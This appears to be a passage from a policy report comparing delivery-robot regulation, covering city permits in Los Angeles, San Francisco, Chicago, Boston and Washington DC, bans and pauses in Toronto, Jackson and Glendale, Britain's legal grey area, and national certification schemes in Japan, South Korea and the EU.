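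Cities have also noticed that robots film sidewalk conditions all day. In June 2026, the Los Angeles City Council's *Adopted Budget Recommendation* (2026) told the Bureau of Engineering to report on using robot data to manage city assets, and Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes similar interest elsewhere. A free survey of cracks would be useful, but Mozee's bureau is already short of money for repairs. A city that comes to rely on the survey also gains a reason to keep the robots, which is a conflict of interest if it is also evaluating them.

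### Five other ways to write a permit

San Francisco allows delivery robots only for testing. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* lists a maximum of three robots per company and nine in the city, and a requirement that a human operator stay within 30 feet. Tests must take place in districts zoned for production, design and repair, away from the streets with the most traffic injuries. The ordinance sets a speed limit of 3 miles per hour. A permit lasts 180 days and can be extended twice by 90 days, for a total of about a year.

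The application process is also strict. The applicant posts notices along the route, the public has 20 days to comment, and the public works director holds a hearing. Opponents can then pay $300 to appeal to the Board of Supervisors, and the company may not operate until the board decides. The scheme was still open in January 2025, when the city revised its *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (San Francisco Public Works, 2025).

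These limits protect pedestrians well, but testing a robot with a minder ten steps behind it in a light-industrial district shows little about how an unaccompanied robot would perform on a busy shopping street. The ordinance also provides no route from testing to commercial service, even for a company that passes every test.

Chicago used an existing permit, the Emerging Business Permit, for its delivery robot pilot. The permit is for businesses that fit no existing license category and lasts two years without renewal. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022) announced that robots could run on sidewalks and crosswalks within zones set by the permit rules. The departments of business affairs and transportation jointly manage the pilot. By early 2026, about 100 robots from Coco and Serve were operating, according to Hoodline's *Chicago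 Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026). The pilot needs a council vote to continue past May 2027.

Boston began by asking how much carbon robots could save on late-night campus deliveries, and how they affect children, older people and disabled people on the sidewalk. Officials consulted the city's disability commission and pedestrian advocates, and held workshops at three library branches, where dozens of children moved around robots and suggested how the robots should signal.

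The resulting terms allow at most 12 robots at first, operating between 5 a.m. and midnight. Robots must not operate during snow emergencies and must keep away from parades and road races. A city is best placed to write this kind of rule because a state law could hardly anticipate every road race. In August 2026, Boston was still looking for companies to take part.

Washington, DC, has gone furthest toward ordinary commercial service. On July 16, 2026, DDOT's *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices* (2026) announced permits for Serve and Coco, which joined Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot. For its first three months, each company may run up to 25 robots in zones of up to one square mile, and it may then expand if it has met the permit's terms. Every company first had to pass a field test of how its robots interact with disabled pedestrians.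 Coco was delivering by August 11, according to WTOP's *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026).

The District's 90-pound weight limit was set by statute, so the department couldn't waive it on its own. According to the bill tracker PRIA, an emergency measure that passed 12–0 lifted the limit from May 30 to August 28, 2026. A longer-lasting bill, which would allow 275 pounds before cargo, advanced on July 14, according to BillTrack50's *B26-0245* (2025). The permits came two days later. The council probably wanted to allow heavier models, and roughly tripling the limit would be a large change for the people who share a sidewalk with them.

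Culver City approved a one-year robot pilot in August 2026. Three council members voted for it and the other two recused themselves, according to the city's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (2026). The council left the details to an operator agreement and regulations that staff would finish afterward. The robots typically travel under 5 miles per hour and within a two-mile radius.

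| City | What the permit allows | Starting limit | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Commercial delivery | 75 robots per company in each base area | Yearly renewal by LADOT |
| San Francisco | Testing, with a person within 30 feet | 3 per company, 9 citywide | Up to two 90-day extensions, then the permit ends |
| Chicago | Commercial delivery in set zones | Set by the permit terms | Council vote before May 2027 |
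| Boston | Small trial | 12 robots | City approval of each increase |
| Washington, DC | Commercial delivery in a starting zone | 25 per company | Compliance, which also lets the company expand |
| Culver City | Commercial delivery for one year | Left to staff regulations | New decision after the year |

The last column matters more than the starting numbers. In Chicago, the robots leave if the council does nothing, while in Washington a company that follows the rules can expand without a new vote. Washington's design is fairer to companies that comply, but it depends heavily on the terms measuring the right things, since a company could meet all of them and still annoy many residents.

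### One ward says no

Chicago's pilot covers the city, but in February 2026 Alderman Daniel La Spata stopped its expansion in the 1st Ward, on the Near Northwest Side. He held a virtual meeting on February 2 and then surveyed residents. About 83 percent of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. La Spata let Coco keep its existing area east of Wood Street but announced that "neither company will be expanding further into the ward".

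The city's 2022 announcement mentions no such veto and leaves the zones to permit rules that two departments administer. La Spata's power seems to come from politics instead. Chicago's council has long deferred to aldermen on matters in their own wards. The companies will need council votes before May 2027, so a company that ignored an alderman now would later have to ask for that alderman's support.

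There is a good argument for deciding at the ward level, because a ward office is closer to the curb ramps than city hall, and La Spata asked residents before acting. But people who answer a ward survey are usually the ones who care most, so the 83 percent figure may not reflect the views of all residents. A ward boundary also means little to a customer who lives a block away on the wrong side of it. The halt didn't stop the companies from growing elsewhere, as Serve's December expansion on the South Side shows. If every alderman had this power, robots would gather in wards where residents were less organized or the alderman favored robots.

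Los Angeles neighborhoods have less say. The Pacific Palisades Community Council (2021) wrote to the city about letting neighborhoods opt in or out, and complained that it had learned of LADOT's citywide proposal only the day before, too late to consider it properly. The rules that followed require companies to document their engagement with neighborhood councils but don't let those councils refuse the robots. LADOT can create a special zone if a neighborhood asks, which would give residents a way to seek local limits while leaving the final decision with a department responsible for the whole city.

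### From Glendale to Culver City

A robot travelling from Glendale to Culver City by way of Hollywood and West Hollywood would cross four city boundaries in about a dozen miles. That is much longer than the deliveries companies describe, which are under 1.5 miles.

1. The robot starts in Glendale, where two companies were operating when the council chose in July 2026 to draft a pilot rather than impose an immediate pause, according to Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. Until that pilot exists, there is no city permit to break.
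2. On entering Los Angeles, it needs an LADOT permit, a Braille sign and a registration in MDS. The 5-mile-per-hour and 100-pound limits apply, and the operator has to log the route if the robot is carrying an order.
3. In West Hollywood, it must avoid substandard sidewalks and answer to a different city hall, whose council was considering a standing ordinance and new operator agreements in December 2025, according to the West Hollywood City Council's *Consideration of an Ordinance Establishing Regulations for Personal Delivery Devices* (2025).
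4. South of West Hollywood, it is back in Los Angeles, under the same permit as before.
5. In Culver City, the operator needs a signed agreement under the one-year pilot, with that city's own limits on collecting and sharing data.

The robot itself has to change very little. One that keeps to 5 miles per hour, weighs under 100 pounds and carries the signs Los Angeles requires would probably be acceptable along most of the route. Its map must also show which sidewalks to avoid in West Hollywood. Administration is the heavier burden, because staff must handle separate agreements, renewal dates and data rules for a single fleet.

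Residents may also have to work out which city to complain to if a robot blocks a ramp on a boundary street, since the answer may depend on which side of the road the robot is on. In Los Angeles, the complaint becomes a 311 ticket that can count against the company's permit. In Glendale, as of July, the city had no permit to withdraw in response. The cities could fix much of this by sharing one application form, one data format and one complaints system, while each kept its own map of where robots may go.

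### Do pilots ever end?

Critics say that calling a program a pilot makes a permanent decision look temporary, and there is plenty of evidence for this in Los Angeles County. Los Angeles intended its program to last one calendar year from the first permit. The rules are now five years old, and according to the 2025 motion, nobody had assessed the results. The two companies had 35 robots, and Serve alone now has 500. West Hollywood began in 2020 with a three-month trial of three robots, operating in daylight with a human chaperone. By February 2024 its staff were arguing for a permanent program.

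Chicago's permits were supposed to be non-renewable, but Hoodline reports that city records show recent renewals. The pilot will be more than four years old when the council has to decide.

Some of this is ordinary learning. West Hollywood added rules along the way, and its council eventually had an ordinance to vote on in public. Los Angeles has also run a pilot properly before. According to LADOT (2025), the city began a one-year scooter pilot in March 2019, extended it by six months to allow time for evaluation, and adopted a permanent program by council vote in March 2021.

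The main problem is that a fleet can grow before it is evaluated. Each new robot adds restaurants, customers and workers who would lose something if the council said no, so a later review is no longer neutral. A council can guard against this by keeping the fleet at its starting size until it receives the report, and by deciding beforehand what result would count as failure. Boston has taken some of these precautions by writing down its questions and keeping its first fleet small, but its terms set no number of blocked ramps or complaints that would end the trial.

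### Who checks the robots?

Permit conditions protect people only if they are enforced, and cities have few staff to enforce them. In Los Angeles, LADOT, the police and the Bureau of Street Services may all enforce the robot rules. The council has asked for an analysis of their responsibilities, which suggests that the division of labor is unclear. Miami-Dade dropped its plan because the fees would not have covered the work.

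Regulating and enforcing Los Angeles's program for scooters and other shared vehicles costs $3.06 million a year, according to the Office of the City Administrative Officer (2025). Robots should cost less to oversee, because that program has covered far more vehicles than any robot fleet, with an average of 12,800 on the streets in its pilot year. But a company with more than 50 robots pays a flat $20,000 a year for its permit, which wouldn't fund one full-time inspector.

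Cities can close some of the enforcement gap by choosing permit conditions that are easy to check. Location data shows whether robots obey speed limits and stay out of closed zones, so one analyst can review a whole fleet from a desk. Because the company being checked supplies the data, Los Angeles sets a heavy penalty for falsifying it. Occasional spot checks with a radar gun or phone camera would show whether the data is accurate.

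Location feeds don't show when a wheelchair user had to reverse to the corner because a robot was in the way. To learn of such incidents, a city needs complaints that its own staff resolve, or someone watching on the street. San Francisco requires each company to let officials observe at least one test session per permit. Washington already has a field test with disabled pedestrians, and repeating it before each expansion would put inspectors on the sidewalk when the company most wants the city's approval.

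## Bans and pauses: keeping the sidewalk for people

Some critics object to delivery robots being on the sidewalk at all, and think better permits and inspections would not address that objection. The fullest statement of this view comes from the British walking charity Living Streets, which launched a campaign against the robots in June 2026.

### The argument and the replies to it

Adam Tranter, a trustee of the charity, calls pavements "some of the last spaces technically still dedicated to people" in *Our pavements are not for sale*. An August 2026 essay in the British magazine UnHerd argues that pavements exist to keep people on foot apart from larger, more powerful traffic. The news site MyJoyOnline quoted a walker who had to dodge a robot and complained of having to give way on "the one strip reserved for walking".

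Sidewalks have never been only for walking. Cities allow food carts and café tables on them, and mobility scooters use them at about the speed of a delivery robot in Britain. Tranter partly concedes this by mentioning badly parked cars and wheelie bins. But a café table stays where the city allowed it, and a scooter carries someone who needs to be there. The claim that sidewalks are for walking is strongest when applied to vehicles with nobody riding or pushing them, which hardly existed on sidewalks before Starship's first trial in the London borough of Greenwich in 2016.

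Opponents also say sidewalks have no room to spare. When Los Angeles was drawing up its rules, Councilmember Koretz said that scooters, encampments, street vendors and illegal signs already congested the sidewalks, according to the local technology site dot.LA. *In My Way* (2025), a survey by Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People, found that 61 percent of blind and partially sighted respondents said they could not make all the journeys they wanted or needed to.

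Koretz's colleague Blumenfield shared these worries but wanted to deal with them upfront instead of "stifling innovation". Parked vehicles come first in RNIB's list of common obstacles, so they are a bigger problem than robots for a council short of space. That is a good reason to act on parked cars, but a poor reason to add another obstacle. The Canadian magazine Policy Options points out that small fleets in Canadian cities have caused few incidents, but that wider use could make such incidents a general problem for walkers and wheelchair users. Because space varies from block to block, scarcity alone is a better reason to close narrow sidewalks to robots than to close a whole city to them.

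*Delivery Robots*, a policy page from the charity Living Streets, objects to companies "using public space for private profit". Couriers and taxis do that too, and a city could charge the robot companies. In Glendale, California, Councilmember Alek Bartrosouf suggested taking a share of their revenue beyond what the city spends on oversight. The campaign's slogan, "our pavements are not for sale", is an objection to this kind of deal. The objection is reasonable, because a council that earns money from robots has a reason to keep them even if walkers suffer.

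Tranter argues that the burden falls on "the people with the least room to give it up", such as wheelchair users and parents with prams. Bicycles can already deliver without emissions, so in Tranter's view the robot mainly saves the company a courier's labor. Starship replies that the robots would help many of the people Tranter describes. According to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Delivery robots could provide major boost to UK economy* (2025), the company expects them to bring shops within reach of disabled people, parents of young children and carers, and to serve outlying areas that have few deliveries now. The same person could benefit from the deliveries and be obstructed by the robots. But Starship's claim is a forecast by a company with a commercial interest, and it answers Tranter only if these people actually order.

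Finally, supporters of bans argue that permits can't fix these problems, because a permit governs how a robot behaves while the fleet keeps growing. In *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements*, which includes an open letter to the transport secretary, Living Streets accuses Starship of launching before there are rules because it is "harder to remove a technology that is already on the streets". The Los Angeles fleet grew before anyone assessed the pilot, which supports this argument.

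Moe and Andrews, in Issues in Science and Technology, believe cities can manage with the powers they have. They suggest that permits require incident reports, accessibility audits and disclosure of how many people supervise the robots remotely, and that cities publish a register of authorized fleets. That is a good approach for a city with enough staff. For a small town, a ban is much easier to enforce, because an officer who sees a robot on the sidewalk knows the company is breaking the rule, while checking a speed limit takes a radar gun or an analyst.

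### Toronto, Jackson and Knoxville

Toronto's ban began with the city's accessibility advisory committee. Wessling (2021), in *Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots*, reported that it responded to a proposed ten-year pilot that would have let robots travel at up to 10 kilometers per hour if they had lights, brakes, insurance and audible signals and yielded to pedestrians. These terms were at least as strict as those in many US state laws, and the speed limit was almost the same as Iowa's. Councillor Kristyn Wong-Tam still called the pilot "yet another dangerous hazard", so the dispute was about whether robots should be on sidewalks at all.

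The ban went to the full council on December 15, 2021, and passed, with a proposed fine of $150. Tiny Mile had already withdrawn its small pink robots, which had been making deliveries in the city with remote drivers since September 2020. The company said it wanted time to work with the authorities and the accessibility community.

The town council of Jackson, Wyoming, unanimously banned delivery robots from town sidewalks, streets and pathways on February 3, 2025, according to Smith, a reporter for the local news site Buckrail. The town had recently received a request to allow them. Councilors decided the streets and sidewalks were too narrow. Town Attorney Lea Colasuonno also told them that police and public works staff could not handle another kind of traffic moving at its own speed alongside cars, bicycles and pedestrians.

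Knoxville, Tennessee, has barred the robots too. State law would stop a city in New Hampshire from following these examples.

### What Glendale voted for

Glendale did not ban delivery robots in the spring of 2026, though some news reports say it did. On March 31 the council voted 3–2 to "bring back" a moratorium, according to Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*. In council business, that means telling staff to return with a draft, which takes effect only if the council adopts it.

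The headline on Butcher's article was misleading, and other outlets went further. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reported that the council had approved a moratorium. Serve seems to have understood the vote the same way, since it said it was disappointed by the "decision to pause operations" and was moving robots to nearby parts of Los Angeles. Four weeks later, McNamara's (2026) newspaper column *Am I the only one who hates delivery robots?* described the robots as "recently banned" and, in the next sentence, the moratorium as "upcoming".

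On May 6, ABC7 reported that the Glendale council had drafted the moratorium but not passed it. CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom* reported that the robots would stay for the time being, though Ardy Kassakhian, who had voted for the moratorium in March and had since become mayor, was still pushing for one.

In July the council declined to adopt the moratorium and voted 3–2 to develop a citywide pilot, with Kassakhian and Vartan Gharpetian opposed, according to Crescenta Valley Weekly. Ara Najarian, who had voted against the moratorium in March, had left the council, and Bartrosouf, who took part in July, favored services that reduce car travel. The moratorium had also lost its third supporter, who must have been Dan Brotman or Elen Asatryan. By July Brotman wanted the robots "regulated but not banned" and Asatryan opposed a moratorium.

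The March vote achieved much of what a pause is meant to achieve. Staff met the operators, studied neighboring cities' rules and surveyed 38 businesses, then proposed a one-year trial with 25 robots per operator in a limited area. The robots kept running throughout, which weakens the claim that a city must take robots off its sidewalks before it can study them. Mayor Kassakhian still objected that discouraging people from going out to pick up a meal took society in the wrong direction, an objection that no study could settle.

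### Chicago's petition

Opponents in Chicago asked for less than a ban in their petition, "Pause the Sidewalk-Robot Program". Coco's robots appeared in two wards in late 2024, and Serve later added 50 across much of the North and West Sides, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. By mid-April 2026 the petition had roughly 40 signatures for every robot in the city. The signers are still a tiny share of Chicago's population and are probably not typical of it.

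Moe and Andrews describe the public demands as clear rules for how robots behave, public consultation and the release of safety data. More than a quarter of the petition's signers also sent in reports of incidents. Collecting reports and asking for data fits a pause better than a permanent ban, which would assume what the evidence will show. A pause also fits the council's calendar, because aldermen could receive the safety data before they vote on the pilot's future. Without that data, they would be voting mostly on anecdotes and company figures.

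The pause has not happened. Living Streets' policy page lists parts of Chicago among places with complete bans, but Alderman La Spata only halted expansion in one ward.

### The legal grey area in Britain

Britain may already ban delivery robots from the pavement. The Highways Act 1835 forbids people to drive carriages there, and nobody has settled whether a delivery robot is a carriage. In 2024 the Department for Transport said that the legal definition of a road includes the pavement, and that the 1835 Act limits the use of vehicles there. This reading is unfavourable to the robot companies, but ministers have not called the robots illegal. In *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*, a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the transport minister Lord Hendy wrote that no court had tested the question.

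If a court ruled that a robot is a carriage, operators would be breaking the law until Parliament changed it. If it ruled otherwise, the robots would be lawful, but there would be no national rules written for them.

Trials depend on informal dealings with councils. In May, the transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in a written answer, *Delivery Services* (2026), that the government had not approved any pavement robot operations. In July he said that where robots operate, they do so "in partnership with the relevant local authority". This is true of some places. Deliveroo, for example, planned to start using Coco's robots in five areas where councils allow them.

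An agreement gives a council very little control if a company can operate without one. Bristol City Council's answer to a freedom-of-information request contradicts the minister. The council said it had issued no licences, permits or agreements for the robots on its pavements, carried out no risk assessments and set no conditions, according to Tranter. In Sheffield, Living Streets says, Starship set up a hub in a scout hut without telling residents or council transport officers. The council's electoral manager found it while checking the building as a polling station, and the council opened a planning investigation.

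In December 2024 the minister Lilian Greenwood said in a written answer, *Delivery Services* (2024), that the government had no plans to legislate on delivery robots. By July 2026 it was seeking powers to run trials under its Regulating for Growth Bill. Local leaders would decide whether to take part, and the government promised detailed public consultation before any permanent rules. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that a separate devolution bill would let local leaders control where the robots may go.

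Warnes (2026), in *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements*, used government emails to show that Starship had lobbied ministers and officials for years before the change. That timing doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the change. Starship had also promised 555 jobs and a new fleet built in Britain if the government clarified the law, an offer likely to get ministers' attention.

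In October 2026 Living Streets called for an outright ban on delivery robots, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). The group's spokesperson said that pavements "should be for people only", but also that deliveries should stop until the country had debated and decided the issue, which would be a pause. On *My pavements are not for sale*, a page for supporters who want to write to their councils, Living Streets likewise asks only for a halt to planned robots while the government considers a legal framework.

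The charity backed its call with a YouGov poll in which 60 percent of people said that delivery robots should not be on pavements. Business Matters noted that the charity gave neither the sample size nor the dates. The supporters' page gives the figure as "half of Britons" and doesn't quote the question. Both versions also report that four in five people expected problems for blind and disabled pedestrians, so they probably come from the same survey, which makes the gap between half and 60 percent hard to explain. Without the question's wording, readers can't tell whether respondents could choose to allow robots under conditions, which is roughly what ministers propose.

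An earlier survey is better documented but covered a different question. YouGov's *Signed, sealed, delivered* found that 37 percent of British online shoppers surveyed in February and March 2025 felt negative about robots delivering packages. Opposition is widespread, but these figures don't show that a majority wants a ban.

Deliveroo's chief executive, Miki Kuusi, says people raise fears about robots in theory, but in practice the machines "blend in". That may be true in some places, but Chicago's petition drew thousands of signatures after people had encountered the robots.

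### What happens after a ban

Bans that a council formally adopts seem to last longer than pauses. Moe and Andrews still listed the bans in Toronto and Jackson in the summer of 2026, more than four years after Toronto's vote. San Francisco issued no testing permit under its 2017 restrictions until 2019. In California, a pause tends to lead to a trial. Long Beach Post's *Long Beach asks delivery robots to leave while it crafts regulations* reported that the city planned a small trial next. Glendale started a trial without pausing first.

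A council can also keep renewing a pause. Kirkland, Washington, stopped accepting building permit applications for the dispensers that serve delivery robots, and the city's *Relating to Personal Delivery Devices* records at least two extensions. A pause on these permits limits new sites but doesn't take robots already in use off the sidewalk.

Whether a ban covers the city's own machines depends on how the council defines a robot. Toronto's proposal covered automated or remote-controlled devices that run on anything but muscle power and carry no passengers. Read literally, that includes a self-driving sweeper owned by the city. Jackson's ordinance covers devices made to transport goods, so it would not cover a sweeper or an inspection robot.

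A council should choose its definition based on the reason for the ban. A ban aimed at private profit can allow a city sweeper, but one meant to keep machines out of walkers' space should cover city robots too. Pleasanton, California, used a robot on its sidewalks for a city project to assess accessibility and safety. Trujano (2026), in *Robot traverses sidewalks, streets in Pleasanton to assess accessibility, safety*, reported that it crossed Main Street against a red light. A "people only" rule that covered city robots would need an exception for such work, with conditions attached, which would be much like the city issuing itself a permit.

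A company can easily move its robots to a neighboring city. Serve takes its Glendale robots each night to a depot in North Hollywood, in Los Angeles, so a Glendale ban would close some sidewalks to them but would not affect the depot or the rest of the market. Kassakhian told the council in March that the robots were not permitted in Burbank or Pasadena, on either side of Glendale. A ban can protect the residents of the city that passes it, but neighboring cities may then see more robots unless they also set limits.

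## National approval of the machine: Japan, South Korea and Europe

A company that wants to run delivery robots in Japan gets a certificate for the robot and notifies the police authorities of the prefecture (the regional tier of government) at least a week ahead. It may then use the sidewalks there without applying to any city. South Korea also certifies the machine nationally, and new European Union rules for manufacturers apply from January 2027. Supporters of this approach want specialists to decide whether a robot is safe and local bodies to decide only where and when it runs.

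### The case for one test

Product law covers how a maker builds and tests a machine, while traffic law covers where the machine may travel and who gives way. A robot's brakes work the same way in neighboring cities, and so does the software that should stop it when the mobile connection drops. If Glendale and Los Angeles each tested the same model, the second test would mostly repeat the first.

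Few councils could run such a test. A specialist examiner can check for problems that residents would notice only after something went wrong, such as a delay in a remote operator's command reaching the robot. An examiner who sees every model can also respond to a defect in one fleet by changing the standard for every fleet.

TBT WTO Indonesia's *Public Notice on Enactment Proposal for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification* records that South Korea notified the World Trade Organization of its draft criteria. Foreign makers could then read the draft and object before the criteria took effect.

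However, a mistake in a national rule affects the whole country. If a city sets a bad limit, its neighbors can see the results and choose differently.

### Japan's wheelchair-sized robots

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act, which took effect on April 1, 2023, created a category called the remotely operated small vehicle, which covers most delivery robots. NEDO's *自動配送ロボット活用の手引き* (2024), a handbook from the national technology agency and the economy ministry, reprints the rules. A robot may be at most 120 centimeters long, 70 wide and 120 high, not counting sensors, the same limits that apply to electric wheelchairs. It must run on an electric motor, have no sharp projections and be unable to exceed 6 kilometers per hour (3.7 miles per hour). It also needs an emergency stop button, in a contrasting color, that a passer-by can easily reach from the front or the back.

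The ordinance sets no maximum weight. The handbook gives 25 to 100 kilograms as a typical maximum load, so two robots that the law treats the same could hit a pedestrian with very different force.

Japan's speed rule limits how fast the machine can go, so an operator cannot turn the speed up on a quiet street. This makes it stricter than it looks beside the American rules, which an operator can meet by changing a software setting.

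On the street the robot follows the rules for pedestrians. It uses the sidewalk, or the right-hand edge of the road where there is no sidewalk, and obeys pedestrian signals. It must also give way to people on foot.

Japan admits self-driving robots only if a human can take over and drive them remotely. The Kagoshima Prefectural Police circular *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (March 2023) explains that a remote stop button is not enough. The operator must be able to drive the robot forward and back, turn it and change its speed. Automatic braking and swerving are acceptable as aids.

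### From certificate to sidewalk

According to the circular, Japan chose a notice instead of a permit because trials had shown that small, slow robots could travel safely like pedestrians if operators took certain precautions. The government therefore saw no need for a general ban with exceptions. It still required a notice because the person in charge of the robot is somewhere else, and the police need to know whom to call.

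1. The maker submits the robot to the Robot Delivery Association, an industry body founded in 2022. According to Yokoyama (2023), in *遠隔操作型小型車の安全基準適合審査について*, the association examines the robot, the remote-control equipment and the two working together. If the maker pairs the robot with different equipment, the review starts again.
2. If the robot passes, the association issues a certificate. If it fails, the maker corrects the documents and resubmits them.
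3. The operator checks the route and maps it. The handbook advises consulting police, road managers and residents as needed.
4. At least a week before starting, the operator notifies the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. The notice gives the route, the place and staffing of the remote control, the kind of load, the position of the emergency stop and the robot's size and top speed.
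5. The commission sends back a number that identifies the operator, who must display it on the robot.

The paperwork varies a little between prefectures. Under the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *遠隔操作型小型車届出等取扱要綱の制定について* (2023), the chief of the local police station accepts the notice after having any defects in it corrected. According to Osaka Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の届出要領について*, Osaka handles notices only at police headquarters and may turn away incomplete ones. Under both sets of instructions, officials check the papers but are not asked to judge whether the service is a good idea for the neighborhood.

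### Who does the examining?

Japan combines certification, in which an examiner must approve the machine before it operates, with notification, in which the operator tells the authorities and goes ahead. The state handles only the notification. The industry association wrote the safety standard and tests robots against it.

The legal requirement for a certificate is also looser than the handbook implies. The handbook says that a robot must currently pass the association's review, but the ordinance calls for a certificate "or" other documents that show the robot's construction and performance, and the Osaka instructions use the same wording. A maker with its own good test data might argue that it needs no certificate, though getting one would probably be quicker.

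Makers can also apply for an optional government type approval, which checks whether the robot can be steered remotely, fits the size and speed limits and has a proper emergency stop. The association's standard covers more of the robot's safety, because it also requires a risk assessment, reliable collision avoidance and remote monitoring of adequate quality.

Companies in the United States helped to write the state laws on their robots, and companies in Japan have helped to write the test. An industry body probably has the best engineers for the job, and all its members would suffer if one robot badly hurt a child. But it also has an interest in getting its members' products onto the street. Publishing the test results would let outsiders check its work.

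### What the police and the road manager can still do

Once a robot is running, local police may direct its remote operator to follow the traffic rules, and in an urgent case they may stop or move the robot themselves. The commission may demand records, inspect the operator's premises and, after a breach, suspend the service until the operator corrects the problem. It can also close a street to robots with a sign, or by an officer's instruction when there is no time to put one up.

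Most everyday corrections are mild. Under Osaka Prefectural Police's standards for instructions to remote operators (*遠隔操作者に対する指示の基準*), if a robot drives in the roadway beside a usable sidewalk, the operator is instructed to move it onto the sidewalk.

Road managers, often the city itself, have much less say. The handbook lists them among the officials to consult where necessary, but an operator can file its notice without their consent. The commission can suspend an operator only after a breach of the law, so a company that follows the rules has a much more secure right to operate than one with a Los Angeles permit.

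### Two kilometers per hour too fast

The online retailer Rakuten has delivered by robot in and around Harumi, a waterfront district of Tokyo, since November 2024. By February 2026 it had ten robots delivering from 26 shops to 188 drop-off points for 100 yen a trip, according to *第11回 自動走行ロボットを活用した配送の実現に向けた官民協議会 議事要旨* (2026), the minutes of a May meeting at the economy ministry (METI).

In March 2026 Rakuten ran its existing robot model at up to 8 kilometers per hour, above the limit of 6 for its category. Los Angeles permits that speed, about 5 miles per hour, on any sidewalk. In Japan, the higher speed made the robot an ordinary motor vehicle under traffic law and a light automobile under vehicle law.

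Rakuten then had to show that a machine the size of a wheelchair met rules written for cars. The robot did not fit on the standard brake tester, so the company compared calculated stopping distances with measured ones. It put reflective tape on the back and obtained an exemption for wheels that stick out from the body. The robots ran only by day because their headlights did not comply, and staff stood by along the route. They made deliveries to six people over two days. Average delivery time fell by about 15 percent.

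Panasonic went through a similar process for a robot that traveled at up to 9 kilometers per hour on the road and more slowly on the sidewalk. The company had hoped to use the rules for electric scooters but ended up using those for very small cars. Toyota's trial of faster robots in a mountain village needed a closed road and tests in front of the national police.

A robot outside the category needs a road-use permit from the local police chief. According to the National Police Agency's *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験の取扱いについて* (2026), the chief must grant it if the trial meets the legal conditions, for example because it is unlikely to obstruct traffic. This protects companies from arbitrary refusals, but they still need months to prepare.

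As these cases show, a single national category makes approval quick for a robot that fits it but very slow for one that nearly fits, and no city can adjust the limits for its own streets. In March 2026 the cabinet decided to study rules for larger and faster robots. Panasonic says the speed limit of 6 kilometers per hour keeps deliveries within about one kilometer of the shop, and estimates that using the road as well would roughly double efficiency.

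### Has one national rule made the business grow?

Nine companies had obtained certificates by May 2026, according to the Robot Delivery Association's *活動報告* (2026). This is the number of companies, so the number of robots on the street could be much higher. Still, Rakuten has only ten robots, compared with Serve's 500 in Los Angeles, where operators need a permit and face a cap.

METI's *第11回 自動走行ロボットを活用した配送の実現に向けた官民協議会（事務局資料）* (2026) lists profitability and public acceptance first among the obstacles. It also includes the cost of the negotiations needed before a service can start, much of which a national law was supposed to remove. Operators in Japan still pay to win local goodwill, which they seem to need even where they don't need local permission.

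Labor is another limit. One remote operator may currently watch four robots, and must watch them constantly by eye. When the operator takes control of one, the others stop. A company with 500 robots in service would therefore need 125 operators on each shift. The association is studying whether one operator could watch more robots and whether constant watching is necessary. Trials have run ten robots at once.

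In May 2026 the association was still planning a system under which operators would report an accident on a public road within 24 hours, so that it could revise its standards. Its secretary general expected accidents to happen as use spread. The police can already demand reports, but for its first three years the certification scheme had no industry-wide way to learn from crashes. Without that information, the association loses much of the advantage of examining every model.

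### South Korea: a certificate that makes the robot a pedestrian

Before 2023, a South Korean company needed a special exemption to put a robot on the sidewalk. The developer Mobin received one in August 2022 and started service the following March. Its entry in Smart City Korea's *Self-driving delivery robot service* (2022) lists the transport and interior ministries, the police and the privacy regulator among the bodies responsible.

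In 2023, South Korea amended its Intelligent Robots Act to introduce a safety certificate for outdoor mobile robots and make insurance compulsory. It also amended its Road Traffic Act to give certified robots the legal status of pedestrians. Smart City Korea's *자율주행 실외 로봇 배송* (2023) puts the limits at 500 kilograms and 15 kilometers per hour, about 1,100 pounds and 9 miles per hour. Heavier robots have lower speed limits. The same status covers patrol robots, so South Korea's category is broader than Japan's, which is for machines that carry people or goods.

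The certificate connects product law to traffic law. A robot that passes the test can use the sidewalk as a pedestrian would, while one that has not passed must rely on exemptions. South Korea's test therefore has more legal weight than Japan's, because Japan's ordinance allows other evidence.

A ministry notice sets out the detailed tests, and the government can revise it without going back to the legislature. The current version is from 2025, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Notification of "Procedures and Standards for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification"*.

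On January 31, 2024, the robot maker ROBOTIS announced that it had received South Korea's first safety certificate for outdoor mobile robots (Kim, 2024, *ROBOTIS, first in Korea to obtain safety certification for outdoor mobile robots*). That summer, one of its 66-kilogram robots was making deliveries in western Seoul, but the headline of an article about it still called for better safety rules before commercial use (Song, 2024, *Avoiding Obstacles and Slowing Down with ‘AI Eyes’*).

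Hyundai received its first certificate in June 2026, for its wheeled platform MobED Pro. Shin (2026), in *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets*, reported that the robot was barred from pedestrian crossings and that the company was likely to start in confined areas. The ban limits a delivery robot to little more than one block or a campus.

That restriction weakens the idea of one test and one mark. Japan similarly requires an additional review if a certified robot's surroundings or way of operating change. Engineers cannot say that a robot is safe without specifying where it will operate, so the national test must partly consider location.

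### Europe: a common market and separate sidewalks

The European Union sets common rules for the machine, but each member state regulates its use on sidewalks. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, replacing an older directive. The maker must assess the risks, remove them through design as far as possible, keep a technical file and declare that the machine complies. The machine then carries the CE mark and can be sold in every member state.

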